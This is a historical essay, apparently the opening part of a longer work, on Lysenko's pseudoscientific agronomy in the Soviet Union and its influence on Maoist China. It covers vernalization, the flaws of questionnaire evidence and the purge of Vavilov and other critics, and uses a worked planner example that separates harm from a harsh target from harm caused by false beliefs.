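# State-enforced pseudoscientific agronomy in the Soviet Union and Maoist China

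## What the doctrines claimed and two ways a plan can fail

Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976) was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family whose farming methods the Soviet government promoted from about 1930 until 1964. He promised quick gains in yield and rejected genetics, and Joseph Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev backed him. Many scientists who disagreed with him lost their posts, and some lost their lives. Historians use the name Lysenkoism for both his doctrines and the political campaign that enforced them. His supporters preferred Michurinism, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, though according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), the two men's main ideas had nothing in common.

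In 1958 the Chinese government under Mao Zedong ordered peasants to sow crops far more densely than was local practice (close planting) and to plough far deeper than usual (deep ploughing), partly on Lysenko's authority. A famine followed. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the number of rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million.

The Soviet and Chinese governments both acted on false ideas about plants. Both also took grain from villages by quota, which can starve people even when the agronomy is sound. Telling the two causes apart requires some dates, some knowledge of how the state collected grain, and an outline of the dispute over heredity.

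### The main events

The Soviet dates mostly follow Borinskaya and colleagues.

- 1928: The grain on offer to the Soviet state falls short of what planners think the towns need. The government turns to coercion and begins to collectivise farms.
- 1929: The government founds VASKhNIL, the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, with the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov as president.
- 1931: The authorities order the immediate use of vernalization, Lysenko's method of chilling moistened seed so that winter cereals will flower after spring sowing.
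- 1932–33: Famine kills about six million people in the Soviet Union.
- 1935: Vavilov loses the presidency of VASKhNIL. Lysenko presents his ideas as Michurinism.
- 1936–38: During Stalin's Great Purge the state shoots 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians. Lysenko becomes its president in 1938.
- 1940–43: The police arrest Vavilov, who dies of starvation in prison.
- August 1948: A VASKhNIL session that Stalin approved in advance condemns genetics, and the state closes down its teaching and research.
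- 1953–56: Stalin dies. More than 300 scientists sign a letter against Lysenko in 1955, and he loses the presidency. China officially rehabilitates genetics in 1956.
- 1958: Mao launches the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China at speed, and peasants join people's communes.
- 1959–61: Famine in China.
- 1961–62: Lysenko serves a second term as president of VASKhNIL.
- October 1964: The Communist Party removes Khrushchev, and Lysenko loses his protector. Genetics then returns to Soviet teaching.
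- 1965: Pavel Lobanov, who chaired the session of August 1948, becomes president of VASKhNIL.

### Collective farms, communes and procurement

Until collectivization at the end of the 1920s, most Soviet peasants farmed their own holdings and could hold back grain when the state's price did not suit them. In a collective farm, or kolkhoz, households pooled their land, animals and tools and worked the fields together under managers who in practice answered to the state. The state ran state farms, or sovkhozes, directly. Soviet leaders expected collectivization to immediately increase the supply of food for the towns, raw materials for industry and grain for export.

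China went further, and by the end of 1958 nearly all its peasants belonged to people's communes, which averaged about 5,000 households each. Production brigades and the teams under them did the work, and officials dictated their hours and farming practices. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not cook for themselves. A single instruction about sowing could therefore change how thousands of families planted in one season, and if it was bad, they had little food of their own to fall back on.

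Both states relied on procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain by farms in quantities that the state set. What a village had left is what Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, call retention:

retention = production − procurement

Villagers can be left with less food because the harvest fails or because the state takes more. Markevich and colleagues conclude that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine there. For China, Meng and colleagues find that villagers kept too much food on average for a severe famine to occur unless some villages kept much less than others. Blaming the deaths on bad agronomy therefore requires showing that it cut production, and by how much.

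### What geneticists held, and what Lysenko held instead

By about 1930, as Sheehan (1978) summarises it, geneticists broadly agreed that heredity is carried by genes, material particles inside the cell that copy themselves and occasionally mutate. Genes sit on the chromosomes, and offspring receive them through the reproductive cells. Changes to the rest of the body during life do not alter them. Geneticists therefore distinguished genotype, the heredity an organism carries, from phenotype, the organism that develops from that heredity in a particular field and season. Wheat grows heavier ears on manured ground, but its descendants do not inherit the extra weight.

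Geneticists could also predict the proportions of traits in offspring. Suppose a breeder crosses a wheat that always has black ears with one that always has white ears, and a single gene decides the colour. Every first-generation plant carries one copy of each version, and all have black ears if black is dominant. When these plants reproduce, on average a quarter of their offspring inherit two black copies, half inherit one of each, and a quarter inherit two white copies. This 1:2:1 ratio gives three black-eared plants for every white-eared one.

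Vavilov defended this science at a Moscow conference in October 1939, where Lysenko also spoke. Both speeches appear in English in Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov's *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940). Vavilov conceded that many useful traits, such as the baking quality of flour, depend on numerous genes and do not follow simple ratios. But he could point to American farmers, who had sown over 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938, and to Canadian breeders, who had checked an epidemic of stem rust with a resistant wheat. The US Department of Agriculture put the extra maize harvest at two and a half million tons.

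Lysenko's retort had some force. He said Soviet breeding stations had inbred cross-pollinating crops for ten to twenty years, and he asked for one variety that this had produced. He also read out Vavilov's earlier complaints that practical breeders ignored genetics. Perhaps Soviet genetics had delivered less than its defenders now claimed. That would be a reason to improve the breeding programme, but it has no bearing on whether genes exist.

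Lysenko stated his theory most fully in his address to the 1948 session, published in English as *Soviet Biology* (1950). He denied that any separate hereditary substance exists and defined heredity as "the property of a living body to require definite conditions" for its life and to respond to conditions in a definite way. He accepted that chromosomes have some role in the cell, but not that they carry genes. He argued that when a plant has to live in unsuitable conditions, its metabolism changes, then its body, then the reproductive cells its body produces, so its descendants come to need the new conditions. This is the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an old idea that biologists associate with Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. Some biologists outside the Soviet Union still held it in the 1940s, though Borinskaya and colleagues note that even they had a low opinion of Lysenko.

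Under the theory, a breeder first "shakes" a plant's heredity by grafting the plant, exposing it to unusual conditions at the right moment of growth, or crossing it with a distant form. The breeder then raises successive generations in the conditions to which the plant should adapt. Lysenko claimed that two or three generations of cold treatment turned spring cereals into winter ones, that a grafted branch could pass inheritable traits to the tree that carried it, and that good cultivation improved the breed as well as the crop. At the 1939 conference, someone in the audience objected that cultivation improves the quality of seed but not its nature. Vavilov disputed the grafting claim by citing experiments in which the tissues of two plants grew interlaced but the cells of each kept their own heredity.

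Lysenko admitted that he had first declared in print, "without any experiment", that Mendel's 3:1 ratio could not hold everywhere. His colleagues later found that families from the same cross split in different proportions, and that some hardly split at all. He took this as a refutation, although the ratio is an average and small families scatter around it. In a family of four plants, the chance that all four have black ears is (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent, so a breeder with many small families should expect a good number to have no white ears. Telling ordinary scatter from a real departure requires statistics, but Lysenko dismissed the ratio as "statistical, not biological". Without statistics, he also had no reliable way to tell whether a treated field had done well because of the treatment or because of the soil.

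He also denied intraspecific competition, the struggle among plants of one species for light, water and nutrients. He held that Darwin had taken this idea from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population outruns food, and that it had no place in a materialist biology. He presented the claim to general readers in November 1947, and several biologists at Moscow University published a reply the same month. For farmers this was the most consequential of his errors, because someone who believes that wheat plants do not compete with each other sees little reason to stop adding seed.

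### A wrong target and a wrong picture

A planner chooses among possible actions. The planner has a target, the outcome he is trying to bring about, and a world model, the beliefs he uses to predict what each action will do. In its simplest form the choice is:

a* = the action a with the highest value of T(m(a))

Here m(a) is the result the planner expects from action a, and T is the score that result gets under the target. The people on the farm have to live with f(a*), the actual result of the chosen action, and they judge it by everything they care about. The plan can harm them because T leaves out something that matters to them, or because m(a) differs from f(a). An artificial intelligence system can go wrong in the same two ways.

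An imaginary village of 100 people needs 25 tonnes of grain a year, or 250 kilograms each. Its fields yield 50 tonnes from the customary 10 tonnes of seed. After the village sets aside 10 tonnes for the next sowing, it has 40 tonnes left, 15 more than it needs to eat.

Suppose first that the planner's target is tonnes delivered to the state, and that he knows all these figures. He can take 15 tonnes, or take 30 by sending men to search the barns. He takes 30, knowing this will leave the village 10 tonnes to eat, two-fifths of what it needs, because his target gives hunger no weight. If the target had given one point for each tonne delivered and subtracted three for each tonne of food the village lacked, taking 30 tonnes would have scored 30 − 3 × 15 = −15, and taking 15 tonnes would have scored 15.

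Now suppose that the state takes nothing and the planner wants only to leave the village as much grain as possible after it sets aside seed. He believes that plants of one species do not crowd each other, so he doubles the seed to 20 tonnes, expecting a harvest of 90 tonnes that would leave 70 after seed. But the plants shade one another, and the harvest is 40 tonnes. That leaves the village 20 tonnes after seed, 5 short of what it needs. The planner meant well, but his false belief about wheat caused the shortage.

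### Two questions for each case

The example suggests two questions about the Soviet and Chinese cases. The questions were written for this comparison and do not come from the historians.

1. Would the harm have happened with the same target and true beliefs?
2. Would it have happened with the same beliefs and a softer target?

A planner softens a target by accepting a smaller amount or by giving weight to the harm that pursuing it does to other people.

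| Harm with true beliefs? | Harm with a softer target? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The target |
| No | Yes | The beliefs |
| No | No | Both together; correcting either would have prevented it |
| Yes | Yes | Either alone was enough, or something else was at work, such as drought |

The barn search falls in the top row. The crowded field falls in the row below it, though there the planner's mistake about wheat can be harmless until he is under pressure to produce more. A planner who would settle for 60 tonnes after seed still doubles the seed, because he believes the old method leaves only 40. One who would settle for 40 leaves the fields alone and never finds out that he was wrong.

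The two sources can also make each other worse. If the planner sows densely and expects 90 tonnes, a state that takes 30 per cent of the expected harvest takes 27 tonnes. The real harvest is 40 tonnes, so the village keeps 13 for food and seed. With true beliefs the planner would have sown as usual and harvested 50 tonnes, the state would have taken 15, and the village would have had exactly enough. With the false belief but no deliveries, the village would have been 5 tonnes short of food. The belief caused a shortage and the quota made it far worse, so where the evidence allows, an account should estimate how much the belief contributed, not only whether it did.

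A hard target can also distort the beliefs of the people who pursue it. Officials who fear punishment for a poor harvest report a good one. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how collectivization damaged Soviet farming and how the authorities then demanded quick remedies from scientists. Geneticists promised new varieties in four or five years and Lysenko promised them in two or three, so the urgency favoured Lysenko, whose promise was less truthful. When vernalization gave disappointing results, he blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

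This makes the question about true beliefs harder to answer. Stalin could hardly have kept both his methods of getting grain and the people around him who would have told him the truth. "True beliefs" can also mean either knowing how wheat grows or knowing how much wheat is in the barn. A government can be right about one and badly wrong about the other, so the answer for each case has to specify which error it assumes the planners corrected.

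## Vernalization: an untested technique becomes national policy, 1929–1936

Farmers in Russia and Ukraine sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer, and a hard frost on ground with little snow can kill the seedlings. In the late 1920s, the Soviet Union lost five million hectares of wheat in one year and seven million in the next, according to *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores 2021), an essay in a socialist magazine. Farmers could not resow the same seed in spring, because without several weeks of cold, winter wheat tends to keep growing leaves and set no grain. Vernalization offered a way around this by chilling the seed in a barn before sowing.

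### What cold does to a winter cereal

A long spell of low but not freezing temperatures enables a winter cereal to flower. *Contemplation on wheat vernalization* (Milec, Strejčková and Šafář, 2023) describes VRN1 as the key gene in this process in wheat and barley. It is active in the leaves and later at the growing tip, where it promotes flowering. The need for cold protects the plant, because a seedling that flowered in a mild November would lose its flowers to frost.

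How much cold a plant needs depends on its variety. For *Genetic Resources for Winter Wheat Cultivation Under Severe Cold in Northern Kazakhstan*, researchers kept 153 wheats at 4 °C for 0, 20 or 40 days and then moved them to a greenhouse. Most needed 20 days before they would form ears, about 9 per cent needed 40, and seven needed none. Some winter cereals need up to 70 days, according to the review *Speed breeding*. Once winter cereals have had the cold they need, they are less able to regain frost tolerance, according to the introduction to *Relationship Between Dehydrin Accumulation and Winter Survival in Winter Wheat and Barley*. A late frost may therefore hurt them more.

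Cold therefore changes when the plant flowers. It does not by itself increase the grain yield, though a crop that ripens a few days early may escape a drought or an autumn frost.

### What Lysenko added

John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia had studied vernalization in the nineteenth century, and the German botanist Gustav Gassner published on it in 1918. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, nobody had observed it to increase yields.

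Lysenko came to the subject in Azerbaijan, where a plant-breeding station had asked him to find legumes that could grow through the winter and feed cattle in early spring. Among the peas he sowed before winter, the Victoria variety ripened first, although it was not known as an early one. He then sowed many crops at different dates and concluded that plants pass through distinct phases, each with its own requirements for temperature or light. The station's head, Nikolai Derevitskii, was a leading specialist in agricultural statistics, which makes Lysenko's later hostility to statistics rather odd.

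Lysenko's defenders have a reasonable case about this early work. *The Unknown Lysenko* (Zhivotovsky 2014), a short book written to restore his reputation, credits him with showing that the cold must act on seed that has already begun to sprout. It also cites the plant scientist R. O. Whyte, who wrote in 1948 that Lysenko's method had revived interest in the subject. Even if all this is right, it concerns only how plants develop. Lysenko also claimed that vernalization would greatly raise yields and that the plant's descendants would inherit the change. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. The grain of a vernalized winter wheat grows into winter wheat that needs the cold again.

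### From a laboratory in Odessa to a national order

In autumn 1929 the new Ukrainian Institute of Genetics and Plant Breeding in Odessa gave Lysenko a laboratory for vernalization. Aleksandr Shlikhter, the Ukrainian People's Commissar (minister) for Agriculture, was already promoting the method as almost a miracle. The usual account gives newspapers much of the credit for Lysenko's fame, but Lukas Joos, in a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, argues that the press repeated what it was told by officials at the Ukrainian ministry, who had their own motives for favouring him.

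In the Soviet *Agricultural Paper* of 11 November 1929, the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov called vernalization promising and advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to use it immediately. Soviet farmers had brought in only one or two harvests since the article appeared. That was too few for a proper trial, because a treatment that makes a crop ripen early may help in a dry summer and do nothing in a wet one.

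Officials soon recommended vernalization for beans, potatoes and cotton as well as wheat, and Lysenko acquired his own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*. Its first issue, dated 1932, carried his results from Ukrainian state and collective farms in 1930. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, farms reportedly used vernalization on many millions of hectares in the early 1930s, though farms and officials had good reason to overstate their compliance.

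Vavilov praised Lysenko's work in 1932 at the International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York, because he saw a use for it in plant breeding. He had collected crop plants from around the world, and breeders cannot easily cross two plants that flower weeks apart. Chilling the seed lets them bring both into flower together, and breeders still do this. Soviet officials instead recommended the procedure as a way to grow more food. After the famine of 1932–33, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, Iakov Iakovlev, told Vavilov to "provide full assistance to Lysenko's work". Vavilov did so in good faith, several years before the police arrested him.

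Russian specialists had earlier rejected another proposed cure for the country's food shortages, Nikolai and Boris Demchinskii's technique for growing cereals in beds. Olga Elina compares that episode with vernalization in another chapter of the book that deJong-Lambert and Krementsov edited, and the editors take her comparison to show the scientific community's role in promoting Lysenko's career. They have a point, since the 1929 article and Vavilov's speech gave officials respectable names to cite. But the four specialists had attached a condition to their approval, which officials dropped. By 1931 the state could also give orders to a growing number of collective farms, so a flat rejection might not have stopped vernalization as it had stopped the Demchinskiis' technique.

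### Questionnaires in place of trials

Lysenko claimed, without having run controlled experiments, that vernalization raised wheat yields by as much as 15 per cent, according to Memorial University's *TD Lysenko (1898–1976)*. The blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019) alleges that the figure came solely from questionnaires that farmers filled in. A blog is a weak source, but the allegation fits what historians report about his methods. Borinskaya and colleagues write that standard tests did not confirm the gains he announced. Maksimov had criticised the statistics in Lysenko's early work on heat and plant growth, and Lysenko responded that mathematics had no place in biology.

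An invented example shows how questionnaires can produce a 15 per cent gain from a treatment that does nothing. Suppose ordinary wheat fields in a region average 800 kilograms per hectare, and a hundred farms each sow one field with vernalized seed. Because the district authorities are watching, managers choose slightly better fields, which would average 840 with any seed. Each farm then gets a questionnaire asking for the vernalized field's yield. Managers with poor results mostly don't reply, because a poor result might look like sabotage or carelessness, and the replies that do come in average 920.

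| Yield of the vernalized field (kg/ha) | Farms with this yield | Farms that reply |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 25 | 5 |
| 840 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,040 | 25 | 25 |

The average over the 50 replies is

(5 × 640 + 20 × 840 + 25 × 1,040) / 50 = 920 kg/ha

which is 15 per cent above 800. The choice of better fields accounts for 40 of the extra 120 kilograms, and the missing replies account for the other 80. Sending out more questionnaires would not help. Ten thousand farms with the same habits would produce the same 15 per cent, and it would look much more convincing.

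A control plot would have exposed the error. If each farm sows half its field with vernalized seed and half with ordinary seed, both halves of a good field yield 1,040 and both halves of a poor one 640, so the difference is zero on every returned form. In real fields the halves also differ by chance. If the vernalized half comes out 50 kilograms ahead on half the farms and 50 behind on the rest, but only the first group replies, the treatment again appears to work. The organisers therefore need every result as well as a control, and they should decide by lot which half gets the treated seed.

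Comparing a farm with its own past would have been no better. Soviet grain yields were higher in 1933–35 than in the poor years 1931–32, so a farm that took up vernalization in 1933 would probably have seen an improvement even without treating its seed. The official averages were also a poor basis for comparison. Ilinykh (2022) reconstructed how officials in Siberia estimated grain yields in the 1930s and found that the figures from the early 1930s were unreliable, with harvest totals that depended more on politics than on the weight of grain in the barns.

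### What the yield data showed

By 1935 the academician Petr Konstantinov had analysed a substantial body of yield data. According to the popular magazine Huxley, he estimated that vernalization added about 4 kilograms per hectare, while Lysenko was claiming twenty times as much. At the ordinary wheat yields of the 1940s, 700–800 kilograms per hectare, Konstantinov's figure is a gain of roughly half of one per cent and Lysenko's a little over 10 per cent.

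The size of each figure also affects how hard it is to test. Suppose that, from chance alone, the difference in yield between two halves of a field has a standard deviation of about 100 kilograms per hectare. With n farms, the average difference has a standard error of 100/√n, and a gain starts to stand out from chance when it is about twice that.

- With 16 farms the standard error is 25, so a real gain of 80 kilograms would be more than three times as large and hard to miss.
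- A gain of 4 kilograms would need a standard error of 2, which takes 2,500 farms.

The 100 is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If Lysenko had been right, a couple of dozen honest paired plots in a few districts could have shown it within a few seasons. A gain that takes thousands of plots to detect is too small to matter to a farmer.

Even with an average effect near zero, vernalization might have produced real gains in some places and losses in others. This is probably the best remaining argument for the method. Whyte thought in 1948 that farmers were unlikely to adopt it generally, except perhaps in parts of countries such as the Soviet Union and India where drought or rain makes a few days' difference in ripening important. That would support using it in districts identified by local trials, but not the order of 1931.

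### Why it failed on the farms

Vernalizing a handful of seed in a laboratory is easy, but treating enough for a farm was difficult. Zhivotovsky gives the requirements as one to two weeks at 5–10 °C for spring wheat and four to seven weeks at lower temperatures for winter wheat. At a plausible sowing rate of 120 kilograms per hectare, 1,000 hectares need 120 tonnes of seed. Workers had to wet it evenly and keep all of it damp and cool in whatever building they had. If the grain got a little too warm or too wet, it overheated or grew long sprouts that snapped off in the sowing machine.

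Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 the method had proved unrealistically laborious and sometimes harmful, because the treated seed germinated less well. Huxley adds that farms had to double the sowing rate to make up for damaged kernels, and that the treatment raised the risk of covered smut, a dangerous fungal disease of grain. Doubling a rate of 120 kilograms per hectare uses another 120 kilograms of grain. Even Lysenko's own gain of 80 kilograms would not have made up for that, and Konstantinov's would have replaced only about a thirtieth of it. Farms that damaged less seed would have lost less, but they would still have needed the extra labour in the weeks before spring sowing.

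Zhivotovsky argues that the idea was sound but the farms lacked the skill to apply it. He writes that experienced specialists got good results on small plots, but each variety in each region needed its own combination of temperature and time, and the country had too few trained people to run the preliminary local experiments needed to find it. He may well be right, but this hardly justifies the policy. The specialists of 1929 had asked for tests before wide use, and those tests would have shown whether ordinary farms could carry out the treatment as well as whether it worked. A technique that succeeds only in expert hands was a poor choice for a country that had just reorganised its farms and was short of agronomists.

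Both the false belief and the hurry contributed to the waste of seed and labour. If officials had known Konstantinov's figure in 1931, they would have had no reason to order vernalization, however badly they wanted grain. They could have found this out from trials if they had been willing to wait a few years for grain. Markevich and colleagues found that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to avoid famine, which points to procurement rather than vernalization as a main cause of the famine of 1932–33.

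### New promises and accusations

Disappointing results did not slow Lysenko down, because he kept offering something new. In this period he promised to breed new varieties in about half the time the geneticists had estimated. The geneticists may already have been under pressure to promise more than they thought possible. Soyfer (2001) writes that a 1931 decree required scientists to produce outstanding new varieties in four to five years, and that the leading breeders and biologists protested.

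Lysenko also pursued his claim about heredity, announcing in 1937 that he had turned Kooperatorka, a winter wheat, into a spring wheat. According to Flores, the experiment used two plants, and one of them died. Critics objected that only controlled experiments on genetically pure plants could give reproducible results. Spring habit is generally dominant in wheat, so if stray pollen from a spring wheat had fertilised a Kooperatorka flower, the resulting seed would probably have grown into a spring plant without any treatment. With one surviving plant, there was no way to tell accidental crossing from a transformation. Treating a hundred plants from a pure line and growing a hundred untreated ones beside them could have settled the question.

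Lysenko had little patience for such criticism and moved on to other subjects. He blamed enemies for the failures of vernalization, and in a 1935 speech with Stalin in the audience he said that the disputes over his experiments were part of the class struggle and that his opponents were class enemies. Further testing was now dangerous as well as unwelcome, because anyone who published a low figure for vernalization could expect to be accused of sabotage. In January 1938 a Soviet farming newspaper called Konstantinov and Vavilov accomplices of the "enemies of the people".

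## Nikolai Vavilov and the purge of critics, 1935–1943

By the mid-1930s Vavilov had organised a network of hundreds of Soviet crop research stations, where agronomists could have checked Lysenko's promises before farms acted on them. Between 1935 and 1943 he lost control of the network, was imprisoned and died, while Lysenko and his allies took over the main institutions.

### What Vavilov had built

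Vavilov, the son of a Moscow shoe-factory owner, studied genetics in England shortly before the First World War. In 1920 he took charge of the state's department of applied botany in Petrograd (later Leningrad), which he turned into the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry. Adams's biographical entry *Vavilov, Nikolay Ivanovich* credits him with organising more than 180 collecting expeditions, 40 of them outside the Soviet Union. By 1940 the institute held more than 250,000 samples, including 36,000 of wheat and nearly 24,000 of legumes.

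The collection was meant to serve breeders, who mostly combine traits that some plant already has and so need access to as many different plants as possible. Vavilov, for example, studied a wheat from Georgia, *Triticum timopheevi*, that resists most of the important wheat diseases, and breeders in several countries later used it as a source of resistance. During the wartime siege of Leningrad the institute's staff guarded the seeds, and several starved rather than eat them. The collection has since grown to more than 320,000 samples, according to *VIR*, a history of the institute.

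To find out where each variety grew well, Vavilov began sowing the same varieties at sites across the country in 1923, eventually using more than 100. Borinskaya and colleagues also credit him with a state system for testing cultivated varieties. By 1935 VASKhNIL had more than 400 experimental stations and over 20,000 staff.

Such a network can test a farming technique in the same way as a variety, by sowing treated and untreated seed side by side. Assuming, as before, that chance differences are about 100 kilograms per hectare, a hundred stations would measure the average effect in one season with a standard error of 10 kilograms. If the gain of 80 kilograms that Lysenko claimed had been real, it would have been eight times the standard error and easy to detect.

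The stations could also find out whether a method works only in some regions. If ten of them are in the dry south-east, three seasons give 30 comparisons there and a standard error of about 18 kilograms, small enough to detect a gain of 80 kilograms in that region even if the method fails everywhere else. If the treated seed rots, the country loses the grain from a few hundred plots rather than millions of hectares.

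This works only if the station staff keep their jobs whatever they find, and if officials wait for the results. In 1931, when Vavilov was still president of the academy, officials ordered vernalization without waiting. Even at its strongest, the network could not stop an order from above, though its staff might have persuaded the government to withdraw one.

In *Izvestia* in November 1933, Vavilov called vernalization a "revolutionary discovery of Soviet science" and cited tests on tens of thousands of varieties. Much of his enthusiasm came from his work as a breeder, because the treatment let him grow wheats from India and South Africa inside the Arctic Circle. Adams thinks he was also responding to critics, who had complained since 1931 that his work brought no quick results. According to The Moscow Times' *Unnatural Selection*, Vavilov had explained to Stalin that improved varieties could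 take up to a dozen years to develop, far longer than the 1931 decree allowed.

The criticism of Vavilov had some basis. He had won his funding partly by promising to transform Soviet farming, and in 1931 he wrote that farmers could grow vegetables and fodder as far north as the tundra.

### From dismissal to arrest

In 1935 Lysenko and Isai Prezent blamed Vavilov for the failures of Soviet agriculture. They and their allies accused him of pandering to foreign science and wasting public money on expeditions. Prezent, who had trained in the social sciences, supplied much of the Marxist argument for Lysenko's doctrines. That year Vavilov lost the presidency of VASKhNIL and his seat on the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest body of the Soviet state. He remained director of his institute in Leningrad and of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics.

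Vavilov's successor as president of VASKhNIL, Aleksandr Muralov, held the post for two years. At a meeting of the academy's leadership in April 1937, Lysenko complained that its heads gave his work too little support. The police arrested Muralov in July and his deputy and replacement, Georgii Meister, in February 1938. The state shot both men and another deputy, A. S. Bondarenko, and Lysenko became president. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges.

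Nikolai Tulaikov, one of the four specialists who had asked for tests of vernalization in 1929, was also purged. He was an authority on farming in dry regions, and his opponents treated his advice to plough the steppe shallowly as sabotage. The police arrested him in 1937, and he died in a labour camp in 1938.

As president, Lysenko appointed one of his followers as Vavilov's assistant and dismissed members of the institute's staff. Vavilov had until then called for cooperation, but he now began to criticise Lysenko openly. He told colleagues in March 1939, "we shall burn, but we shall not retreat from our convictions". *A history of the world collection of plant genetic resources in Russia* (Loskutov, 1999) describes how VASKhNIL's presidium rejected his report on the institute's work on 23 May. In June Prezent and Lysenko wrote to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of government, that Vavilov's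 public statements were anti-Soviet. They also complained that he and other geneticists were trying to make it seem that the Soviet Union persecuted science.

At the Moscow conference that October, Lysenko and Prezent repeatedly interrupted Vavilov. Vavilov asked for full facilities for experiments on disputed questions, including his opponents' experiments, and for accurate tests of any new measure before farms adopted it. In November, at Lysenko's proposal, he ordered his institute to end its genetics research.

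Vavilov then met with Stalin. His colleague E. S. Yakushevsky, who saw him a week later, recalled that Stalin had kept Vavilov standing and mocked him for fiddling with flowers and grafts instead of helping agriculture as Lysenko did. After about an hour Stalin cut him off. Yakushevsky was not in the room, so the general tone of his account is probably more reliable than the exact words.

On 6 August 1940 Vavilov was in Chernovtsy, in western Ukraine, collecting crops in territory the Soviet Union had just annexed. Several men drove up to the student hostel where he was staying and told him he had an urgent call from Moscow, and his travelling companions never saw him again.

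The police investigator, A. G. Khvat, questioned Vavilov for ten to thirteen hours at a time, mostly at night. On 24 August Vavilov confessed to belonging to an anti-Soviet organisation inside the agriculture ministry, but he never admitted to spying. Loskutov reports 400 interrogations over 11 months. Vavilov wrote a history of agriculture in his cell during a break of about six months in the questioning.

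A military court tried Vavilov on 9 July 1941, in a hearing that he said lasted several minutes. The judges found that he had led a secret "Peasant Labour Party", sabotaged collective farming and passed state secrets to émigrés, and they sentenced him to death. He appealed for a pardon that evening, and the state refused it 17 days later.

Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, and his former teacher Dmitrii Pryanishnikov persuaded the authorities to commute the sentence. Adams gives the new term as ten years, while other accounts give twenty. In October 1941, as German troops approached Moscow, the police moved Vavilov to a prison in Saratov, where he spent several months in an underground death cell without enough to eat. He died in the prison on 26 January 1943.

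### Losses at the Institute of Plant Industry

After Vavilov's arrest, Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics. Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had sided with Lysenko, became head of the Institute of Plant Industry and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. Borinskaya and colleagues compare the losses there with those among all biologists in Nazi Germany and conclude that this one institute suffered more.

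| | Institute of Plant Industry | Biologists in Nazi Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Shot, murdered or died in prison | at least 10 | 2 |
| Imprisoned or exiled, later freed | 12 | no figure given |
| Dismissed | more than 26 | 39 |

The totals, at least 48 against 41, are closer than the conclusion suggests. The German figures come from a study of universities and the Kaiser Wilhelm research institutes, so they probably leave out schoolteachers, museum staff and biologists in occupied countries. The Soviet list is also incomplete, and Borinskaya and colleagues expect the true number to be higher. The table omits the number of people employed in each group, so we cannot tell from it which group was in more danger.

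The Nazis dismissed many biologists because they were Jewish, regardless of their scientific views, whereas Vavilov's followers lost their posts largely because of the side they had taken in a scientific dispute. The number of deaths is the most telling part of the comparison, because losing at least ten leading researchers from one institute is a very large loss for a field as small as plant genetics.

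### Which channels of error correction stayed open

Field trials suffered most, because independent tests of Lysenko's techniques became dangerous. In the order for Vavilov's arrest, the police listed as an offence that he had set several departments of his institute to work on discrediting the theories of Lysenko and Michurin. They were treating an ordinary part of science, trying to prove a method wrong, as evidence of a crime. An agronomist who found that one of Lysenko's methods failed would also have been reporting to an academy whose president had invented it. Breeders could still compare new varieties, and good new wheats could still reach farms. In 1939 Vavilov claimed that cultivars bred on genetic principles covered tens of millions of hectares.

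Statistics came under pressure but survived. Konstantinov, who had calculated how little vernalization added to yields, kept his post at the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow until 1948, although a newspaper had linked him with the "enemies of the people" in 1938. His methods remained available, but after 1938 station staff had good reason not to send statisticians honest yield data that would embarrass Lysenko, the president of VASKhNIL.

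Both sides could still argue about heredity in print. The journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* organised the October 1939 conference, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko's ideas until 1948. But the argument was unequal, because geneticists offered scientific evidence while Lysenko's supporters made political accusations in the national newspapers. Vavilov complained in 1939 that publishers had stopped issuing translations of foreign books on genetics and plant breeding. In February 1940 he advised a correspondent to leave polemics out of a publication, because nobody could "out-talk the 'Prezents'".

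In the 1930s Soviet geneticists began to lose contact with foreign scientists, who could report a method's failure without fearing the Soviet police. Vavilov made his last journey abroad in 1932–33. The international genetics congress planned for Moscow in August 1937 took place in Edinburgh two years later. Vavilov had been elected its president but could not attend. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who had joined Vavilov's Institute of Genetics in 1933, left in 1937. The Royal Society in London elected Vavilov a foreign member in 1942, when he was already in prison. Contacts revived somewhat after the war. In 1946 Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books so that his colleagues could judge it.

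Teaching changed least, and schools and universities went on teaching genetics and evolutionary biology until 1948. At the end of 1938, Vavilov gave five lectures on the history of genetics to doctoral students and young researchers in Moscow. This teaching continued to produce people who knew that Lysenko was wrong, but lecturers had no authority over the orders given to collective farms.

By 1943, Soviet leaders could still find professors in Moscow who would tell them that Lysenko was wrong about genes. But it had become much harder to find out how his methods performed on ordinary farms, which they needed to know to avoid repeating the mistake of 1931.

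### How far Lysenko caused the arrests

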